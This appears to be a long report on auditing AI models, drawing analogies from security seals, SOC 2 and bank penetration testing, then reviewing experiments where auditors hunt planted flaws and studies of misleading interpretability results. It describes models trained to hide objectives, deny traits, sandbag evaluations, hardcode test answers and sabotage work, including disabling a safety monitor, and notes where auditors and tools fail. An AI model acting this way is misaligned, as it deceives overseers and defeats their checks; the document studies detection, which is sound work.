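Many websites display a seal from an outside company that vouches for their security or honesty. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014), in *Clubbing Seals*, studied the companies that sell security seals. In a later talk on this research, Van Goethem (2015) described "a real lack of thoroughness" among these companies. Seals could also help attackers by making a fraudulent copy of a website look more convincing, or by revealing which sites had flaws without the attacker having to probe them. If a seller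 withdraws its seal from a site that fails a scan, for example, anyone who notices the missing seal can infer that the site may have a flaw.

A similar problem could arise with AI audits. If auditors normally published a clearance within a week of finishing, a longer silence would suggest that they had found a problem, and outsiders might infer this before the developer had fixed it. Publishing every result after the same fixed delay would give the developer time to act and make the silence uninformative.

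A lax certificate can mislead buyers. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) reports that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of such certificates, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman used SiteAdvisor's safety ratings to compare the two groups in a sample of over 500,000 popular websites. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, also by Edelman, gives the figures as 5.4% of certified sites and 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for each site's popularity and basic type.

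Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people it suits least. A certificate helps a dubious site much more than an honest, well-known one. If the certifier barely checks, the dubious sites apply and pass. Suppose 2.5% of all sites are untrustworthy, these sites are three times as likely to apply as the rest, and the certifier rejects a quarter of the untrustworthy applicants and none of the others. About 5.5% of certified sites will then be untrustworthy, so a buyer who prefers certified sites will do worse than one who ignores certificates.

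TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn its certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both facts are compatible with Edelman's result, because neither shows how many bad applicants TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's better argument was that its standards covered privacy, so a site could meet them and still earn a poor safety rating for some other reason. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

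Adverse selection depends on how strict the certifier is. Edelman contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements. A strict certifier can attract better applicants, through the signalling that Simunic and Stein described in accounting. If AI audits are voluntary, a lenient auditor would add to the number of false clearances both by making mistakes and by attracting developers whose models are more likely to have problems.

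### When the client chooses the laboratory

Banks rely on laboratories to certify equipment such as the terminals where customers enter their PINs. The manufacturer commonly chooses and pays the laboratory, although a flaw may cost banks and their customers more than it costs the manufacturer. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most of banking's security certification standards back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense on protecting classified information. In a summary of the article, Murdoch writes that failure to follow the report's recommendations can explain why flaws in certified banking systems went undetected for so long. A military department that evaluates a system for its own use suffers the consequences of a missed flaw, whereas a manufacturer paying for certification suffers much less from one and may prefer a quick pass.

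Accountants have recently faced the same problem with SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on how well a company, often a software supplier, protects its customers' data. Many businesses ask for one before they buy. Vendors now sell software that collects the evidence and helps draft the paperwork, and some promise a fast, cheap report. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), accountants warn that high volume may reduce quality and objectivity.

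Delve, a start-up that sold such software, told Inc. magazine in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March, an anonymous author accused the company in *Delve* (Deepdelver, 2026) of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026), the author worked for a client of Delve and began investigating after a reported leak of several hundred clients' audit reports. Delve attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates. The accusations remain unproven, and templates could plausibly explain some of the shared wording, so similar text alone would not prove that an auditor had skipped the work.

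Accountants from other firms periodically review an accounting firm's work, as Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has told these reviewers to look for more than similar text. Reading a single file often won't expose mass-produced reports, because each one may look adequate alone. If the timetable seems unreasonably short, the reviewers may compare several engagements, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Clients with different systems should not all need the same ones. An expert then rechecks some of the reviewers' conclusions.

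This comparison would also work for interpretability audits. If an auditor used the same probes, thresholds and sample sizes on five very different models and finished each audit in three days, a reviewer would have good reason to ask how the auditor had adapted the work to each model.

The software vendors can also put pressure on auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns accountants about agreements that let a vendor influence the scope or timing of an audit, the evidence the auditor can obtain, or what the auditor can say about deficiencies. An AI auditor that depends on a developer's own interpretability software would be in a similar position, even if someone else paid its fee.

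### Bank tests with a supervisor in the room

Financial supervisors have a stronger model, called threat-led testing, for the largest banks. Specialists first study which criminals or hostile states are likely to attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers over weeks or months. BSI's *Attack Simulation and Penetration Testing* (2019), a testing firm's datasheet, explains that such an exercise generally covers the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, whereas an ordinary penetration test covers a specific set of assets. The bank's defenders typically don't know the test is taking place, so it also measures how they respond.

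CBEST is the Bank of England's framework for threat-led penetration testing. Knowles and colleagues placed it at the top of their five tiers of British security assessment, and noted that its testers may receive intelligence from the government. CREST created qualifications for those who lead and carry out these tests. The European Central Bank and national central banks in the European Union developed a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required selected financial firms to undergo threat-led testing since January 2025.

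DORA divides control of the test between the bank and its supervisor:

- The bank works out which of its critical functions the test should cover, and the supervisor has to validate that scope. The test takes place on live systems, normally at least once every three years.
- The testers need proven expertise, insurance, and certification or a formal code of conduct. The most important banks must hire outsiders. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must bring in outside testers for at least every third test.
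- Afterwards the supervisor receives a summary of the findings, the bank's plans for fixing them, and documents showing that the test followed the rules. It then issues an attestation that supervisors in other EU countries can rely on.

The bank still chooses and pays its outside testers, so the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed is still present. But the bank can't get an easy pass by leaving its weakest critical system out of the test, unless the supervisor fails to notice. The supervisor can also compare results across banks, which a single client cannot do. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) provides a standard template meant to make such comparisons easier in a related scheme.

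Penetration test findings are not normally made public, since they would help attackers. This secrecy is a reasonable compromise when a competent supervisor reads the findings and can order repairs. The same arrangement would be less reassuring for AI if no public authority had the staff to judge whether an audit's scope made sense. A group of insurers or large customers could approve the scope instead, but if a developer ignored the results, they could only refuse to do business with it.

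It is easier to approve the scope of a bank's penetration test than the scope of an AI model's audit. A supervisor can check the bank's scope against a list of the systems that handle payments and ask why one is missing, but nobody has a complete list of the goals a model might conceal. The parties to an audit can list the model versions, tools and training records it covers, but the scope will still omit any question that nobody thought of.

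### Proof of a break-in

Penetration testers have an advantage over interpretability auditors because they can demonstrate what they found. If a bank's engineers doubt that outsiders can reach the customer database, the testers can leave a harmless file in it. The engineers can then dispute how likely or serious a real attack would be, but not whether it is possible. A demonstration also protects testers from pressure, because it is harder for a client to talk them out of a finding that anyone with access can repeat.

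A penetration tester can prove a flaw by breaking in, but an auditor who reports that a model conceals a goal has no equivalent proof. Other teams can repeat the auditor's probe and steering results, but the developer can still dispute what they mean. The closest equivalent to a break-in is a prompt that makes the unaltered model misbehave, which interpretability sometimes helps the auditor find. Such a prompt proves that the model can behave badly, although the reason may remain in dispute. Auditors should look for one whenever they can, but a contract that counted only demonstrated misbehaviour as a finding would exclude cases in which the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

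A penetration tester who fails to get in has not proved that nobody can, and an interpretability auditor who finds nothing is in much the same position. The best evidence for how much weight to give a clean result is the tester's record on systems with known flaws, and the payment-card study shows that researchers can measure this for a few thousand dollars or less. They can measure interpretability auditors the same way if someone first trains models with hidden flaws. This is harder than misconfiguring a shop, because the planted flaw has to resemble one that might arise by itself.

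## Experiments with planted flaws: can auditors find what is hidden in a model?

Researchers have begun to test auditors on language models with planted flaws. One team trains an ordinary model to have a known trait, such as flattering every user, and often trains it further to deny having the trait. Researchers call the result a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. The auditors, who may be people or AI agents, then examine the model without knowing the trait, and the first team scores their answers.

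The participants in these experiments have no client to please and every reason to report what they find. The experiments therefore measure whether auditors can find flaws, but not whether an auditor who wanted to keep a client would report them.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a second model that scores replies during training to teach the main model which replies to give. Reward models make mistakes, and the main model was meant to pursue high scores even where that made its replies worse for the user. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

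Anthropic reused the game in 2026 to test its natural language autoencoders. The company describes the target as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation drove dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditor could easily notice one of these habits without finding the motivation behind it.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts through an interface did not. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by inspecting the model's active features.

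This result is often cited as evidence for white-box access, and it is some evidence, but it comes from only four teams and a single model. The teams that had the weights also had the training data, so comparing teams can't show how much each contributed. The training data may also have been unusually helpful. Sheshadri and colleagues plant a trait by training the model on documents that describe it, a method they say this experiment inspired. Anyone who searches such data for odd passages has a good chance of finding the trait described there. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such description.

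### Automated auditors play the same game

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by using AI agents, which can repeat the game from scratch. An agent that investigated the same model found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and the system pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A second agent, which writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. A third agent looked for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review its findings.

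Anthropic reports that both interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning the game. This fits the human result, which also can't be credited to either method alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that it developed the investigating agent on the same game used to test it, so the 42% figure may overstate the agent's ability.

### Fifty-six models with fourteen secrets

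AuditBench uses many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. One behaviour is trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. Another is responding to an impossible programming task by writing the expected test answers into the code and presenting this as a solution. For each behaviour, two copies learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one copy was then trained less strongly than the other against confessing.

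The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each target with each tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
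|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Forcing the opening words of a reply, sampling the user's next message, or continuing plain text, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forcing the opening words, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
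| Results of an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's activations, but they do need an interface that lets the auditor control how a conversation is laid out. A developer's ordinary product may not offer one, so an auditor who wants to use these tools should have the contract require it.

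Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real audit report that listed ten possible flaws, nine of them imaginary, would be nearly useless to a buyer. The agent was also not penalized for wrong guesses, since every target had a flaw to find. However, a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might well do better with the same tools.

Success rates also varied widely with how the target models were trained. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

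This difference affects how much a reader can learn from a clean report. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58% of flaws, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

### Having the clue and missing the answer

Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In the model that cheats on programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was a strong hint. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested whether the model was faking its solutions.

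The agent did better with the model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation. In the version that had learned from documents and received the weaker training, it found the bias in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in eight attempts. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

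Agents also neglected good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Much of the improvement in the table came from having a second model do this work automatically.

Other tools harmed the agent's audits. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent pursued these false leads. Agents that read the results of the automated search questioned the target about a third as often as agents without those results. They more often found a model that defers to users' mistakes (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17), but less often found one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

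A demonstration that a tool can reveal a known trait is weak evidence that an audit using the tool will find an unknown one, because the person giving the demonstration already knows which of several hundred features to point at. Someone choosing an auditor should ask how well the auditor's people and tools together perform on models whose flaws the team does not know.

### Accusing a sound model

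Most of these games can't measure false alarms, because they score investigators only on targets that have a planted trait. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models without one. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The UK AI Security Institute led the exercise, in which investigators received five models, two of which sandbagged.

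The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They identified one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three sound ones. In the second phase, they had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They again identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged two of the three sound ones. They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

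The opposing team had deliberately made some of the sound models look suspicious, so the false-alarm rate is for a hard case. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a single team and so few models can't support general rates. One success in two gives a 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate of about 1% to 99%. Still, the experiment shows that a skilled team with weeks of working time can be confidently wrong, both in flagging sound models and in clearing flawed ones. The only model the investigators said they would deploy was one of the sandbaggers.

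Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result on an easier problem in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. Three of the five models had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but had not learned to hide it from auditors. One human auditor, working with an automated agent, classified all five models correctly within two hours.

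The auditor put the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each sound model. Both sound models still raised some red flags that a real audit would have had to follow up, so even this success would have taken up some of a developer's time. The method was also purely behavioural, consisting of about 2,100 test conversations and a person who read the most suspicious ones.

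That reading was decisive, because the automated agent's own report and scores exposed only one saboteur. In its notes on individual conversations, the agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a safety monitor had instead disabled the monitor's ability to detect misconduct. A single example like that should outweigh a reassuring average. If an audit contract pays only for summary scores, the most important evidence the auditor's software found could be left out.

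### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues' argument that auditors with more access miss fewer flaws holds in some experiments and not in others.

In AuditBench, the benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. They lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points on both groups that had received the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these groups a naturally flawed model would resemble.

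*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a newer method that does better on the same models. It adds a small set of trained weights to the target, which makes the target describe what it has learned. Agents with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method in that comparison and 44% for the best other white-box method. The lead may be slight, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their planted flaw at least once. Auditors can use the adapter only if they have permission to alter the weights, so these results give some support for requesting that permission.

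A fair test of white-box tools has to measure what they add to simply questioning the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 720 small models. Each model used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about the case. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. Another language model then saw ten decisions by a target model, plus the output of at most one tool, and predicted the target's decisions in new cases.

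| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model was truthful, asking it worked best. When it was silent or lied, the only tools that helped were the gradient methods, which estimate how much each fact pushed the decision one way or the other. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of a computation inside the model, added nothing reliable.

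Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I*/2),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decisions, beyond what the auditor already has from its examples and the model's explanation. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) If the model has already explained itself fully, *I* is zero and the best tool in the world adds nothing. If *I* is 0.005, the gain can't exceed five percentage points. The limit applies to an ideal auditor, and a real one may get much less out of the same information.

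The sparse autoencoder seems to have failed because a model represents a car's colour whether or not colour affects its decision, so a feature for "red" is active either way. Zhong and colleagues tested whether each tool's scores could separate the facts in the rule from the other facts. The autoencoder did no better than guessing (0.5), while the gradient methods scored above 0.79. A feature labelled "suspects a test" could likewise be active in a model that does not act on the suspicion.

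The gradient methods' advantage was largest when examples were scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, the best gradient method added about ten percentage points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. This supports white-box access for rushed audits. Still, these were small models with tidy rules, and real hidden behaviour won't usually come as a list of ten labelled facts.

### Trading access against data and computing power

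A developer that refuses deep access may offer more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues measured when extra queries make up for shallower access by training probes with different amounts of access, data and computing power and comparing the results.

An auditor who sends an input may suspect that the developer has sent back the model's answer to a different, more convenient input. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. A probe that saw only the final answers scored 0.5, the same as guessing, however much data and computing power it had. On average, the probe's score rose by 0.08 when it also saw the classifier's raw score for each answer, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The middle layer added almost nothing, and queries beyond about 100 per model hardly helped. A developer can easily swap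 an answer but would find it much harder to fake every layer of activations that should have led to it, so an auditor who distrusts the developer has a specific reason to want to see the activations.

When the task is detecting lies by language models, more labelled data can make up for more of the missing access. Going from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts raised the average score by about 0.17 without access to hidden layers, and by about 0.06 with it. The value of access also varied between models. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. A rule on access that suits one developer's model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another's.

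More of the same data can make an audit worse. On kinds of lie that the probes had not trained on, extra transcripts lowered the average score by 0.015 to 0.028 when the probes had access to hidden layers, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. A probe 25 times larger gained 0.03. On one of the new kinds, probes for two of the models fell to the level of guessing. An auditor should probably spend money on different kinds of example before adding more of one kind.

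### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Planted traits may be easier to find than traits that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a trait by briefly training the model on one narrow subject, which Sheshadri and colleagues note changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A trait that developed gradually might be spread across more of it. But planted traits may also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to deny them. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that had come to sandbag for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas theirs could sandbag without reasoning about it.

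Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a quirk affects how easily tools find it. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They planted each quirk by seven training methods and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often, so any difference in how easily a tool found it should come mostly from the training method.

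Activation oracles led to a correct identification about 41% of the time on average, but only about 11% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's ordinary training data, the most realistic of the seven methods. No method was hardest for every tool and quirk, and the order of difficulty often changed with a different base model. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

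The strongest results also relied on comparing the model with its original version, without the planted flaw. An auditor of a commercial model seldom has such an original to compare against. Checkpoints saved earlier in training might partly replace it, which would be another reason to ask for them. The models in this study had only about a billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the comparison with dangerous traits in commercial-scale models.

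Planting a flaw can also damage the model, and a tool may then score poorly because of the damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the models from Pando. In ordinary conversation, these models scored 86% as well as the model they came from, and their written reasoning had become noticeably different. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, which repaired much of this. The logit lens, a tool that translates a layer's activations into the words they make more likely, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of Pando's discouraging results may therefore be too pessimistic, though the evidence covers only that tool.

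Some models may rarely show the trait planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B, a smaller model than the one behind the main results. Seven showed their trait on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. An agent that fails to name a trait the model rarely shows has arguably made no mistake. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed the planted trait more than the original did, but a small increase would satisfy that test.

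*Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether an advantage measured on planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. That seems right, so a buyer shouldn't take a detection rate of 58% on AuditBench to mean that the auditor will find 58% of real flaws. The rate is more useful for comparing two auditors who examined the same models, provided that some of the models have no planted trait and the rest have traits planted in several ways. The comparison also has to use models and questions that nobody has seen beforehand, because a developer could prepare a model for a test it knew was coming.

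## Studies of unreliable findings: when interpretability results mislead

An auditor can apply accepted methods carefully and still describe a mechanism that the model doesn't have. In an audit of a commercial model, unlike a planted-flaw test, nobody knows the right answer to check the findings against. Some methods produce sensible-looking findings even from networks that have learned nothing. Others support several incompatible explanations of the same network, each of which passes the usual tests.

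### Findings in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures many spots, some of which will match any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI. Its experiments use untrained networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model. They also trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better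 than the probes on the random copies.

A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a probe can still pick up traces of words like "awful". The comparison with guessing credits the network with information that was already in the text. The comparison with random copies measures what training added. If *k* of *B* random copies score at least as high as the real model, the chance of a result this good without any learned mechanism is about

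*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

With 20 copies, none of which matches the real model, *p* is 1/21, or just under 5%.

Some findings hold up under this test, but the effect is smaller. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations. The model's representations of the place names already explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and by the last layers the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. The model had learned some geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

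Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature, then score the label by how well it predicts where in a text the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for versions of them with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced the word representations with noise. A good score therefore shows that a feature follows some pattern in the text, which may be unrelated to what the model learned.

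The features themselves did differ, in that those from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which label scores did distinguish trained single-layer networks from random ones. So the average score is unreliable, but an individual feature may still be sound. An auditor whose "deception" feature is active in many differently worded passages about deception has better evidence than one whose feature responds mainly to the word "lie".

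Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four leading designs all captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An audit that relies on autoencoders could therefore miss a hidden goal that rarely influences a model's behaviour, since such a goal may well be represented by a rare feature.

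Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted, against 0.90 for normal ones; 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts; and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. One of the three kinds of partly random autoencoder is a weaker test than it sounds, because each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed above 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, so it had plenty of room to learn.

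### Several explanations of one network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of how two careful researchers can disagree. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still right, and concludes that A produces it. Another switches off A and concludes that B produces it. Both have found a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour alone, and both circuits pass the standard test perfectly.

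A different experiment would show that both accounts are incomplete. If the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the account that credits only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead contradicts the account that credits only A in the same way. The right experiment is obvious in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between competing accounts.

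Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a tiny trained network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced this behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like them under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

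As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest did not resolve the ambiguity, because several were often equally simple or nearly so.

The problem might be milder in language models, which are very different from these networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks, and language models perform many more. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

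They also consider the reply that having several valid explanations does no harm as long as each is useful. That is reasonable if an auditor only wants to predict when a model will misbehave, since any explanation that predicts well will do. It is less convincing when the auditor reports that a model behaves well because the model suspects it is being tested. That finding depends on which explanation is true, because a rival explanation might clear the model.

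Published interpretability studies have already contradicted each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers on how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as one shuffle of a deck of cards followed by another. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (2025) later brought both accounts into a single framework and found that each was partly right. The two papers' experimental methods had made their results impossible to compare directly, and it took this third team to discover the problem, even though the networks were small and anyone could study them. When a model is secret and only one audit exists, readers have no other team's work to check it against.

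Small choices of method can produce such disagreements. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of second prompt in activation patching can change the outcome, and that an unnatural prompt can push the model into states it never normally enters. The ranking of the important components can also change if the auditor measures probabilities instead of the raw scores the model calculates them from.

Chance alone can change the findings. Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second run with different numbers often finds fewer than half of the same features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a great deal. An auditor who finds a worrying rare feature should therefore retrain the autoencoder and check whether the feature returns.

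### Simple probes and the case for sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simple probes at detecting that a user wants help with something harmful. They trained both on 4,046 prompts, some with added text meant to trick a model into complying, and tested both on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with tricks left out of the training set. They expected the autoencoders to do better on the new prompts because a few meaningful features should be less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns.

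A linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum, scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. The best single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team moved its effort away from basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing similar results from other groups.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team admits that "we were initially tricked by promising results". The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, but the advantages repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong simple method. An auditor who stopped at the first promising result would have reported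 an advantage that didn't exist.

These comparisons don't show that simple probes are always reliable. Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples of harmful requests. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on new kinds of lie.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders say such tests measure the wrong ability. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between acting on a concept the researcher already has in mind and discovering one the researcher hasn't thought of. Most of the negative results concern the first task. Autoencoders suit the second because they need no labelled examples. Peng and colleagues point to successes such as finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it.

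The Google DeepMind team's experience partly supports them. While inspecting features, the researchers noticed that their harmless prompts included questions but their harmful ones were all instructions. They corrected this imbalance, since their probes might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could use simpler tools to find similar faults in data.

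Peng and colleagues' argument applies directly to audits because an auditor looking for a concealed goal is trying to discover something unknown. Evidence from planted flaws is mixed. Features helped an agent find a hidden bias in one AuditBench model but added nothing reliable in Pando. Their argument is a good reason to use autoencoders to find leads, but not to report a lead that has not passed a separate test.

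Some of the methods are also improving. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which researchers train a language model together with its autoencoder and keep the feature directions nearly perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description in terms of features, which removes much of the ambiguity. A developer could build a model this way, but an outside auditor who applied the method to a finished model would change the model being audited.

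Another 2026 method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly an activation pushes the model towards producing each word later. The auditor can alter the activation in the same direction and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. The method works mainly in the middle layers and gives words or fragments of words, so "photo" might be the start of several words with different meanings.

### Ten thousand features and a hundred chance findings

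Suppose an auditor uses an autoencoder with 10,000 features to compare a model's activations in safety tests and in ordinary conversations. The auditor checks whether each feature is more active in the tests, using a statistical threshold that an irrelevant feature has a 1% chance of passing. Even if no feature has anything to do with being tested, about 100 (10,000 × 0.01) will pass.

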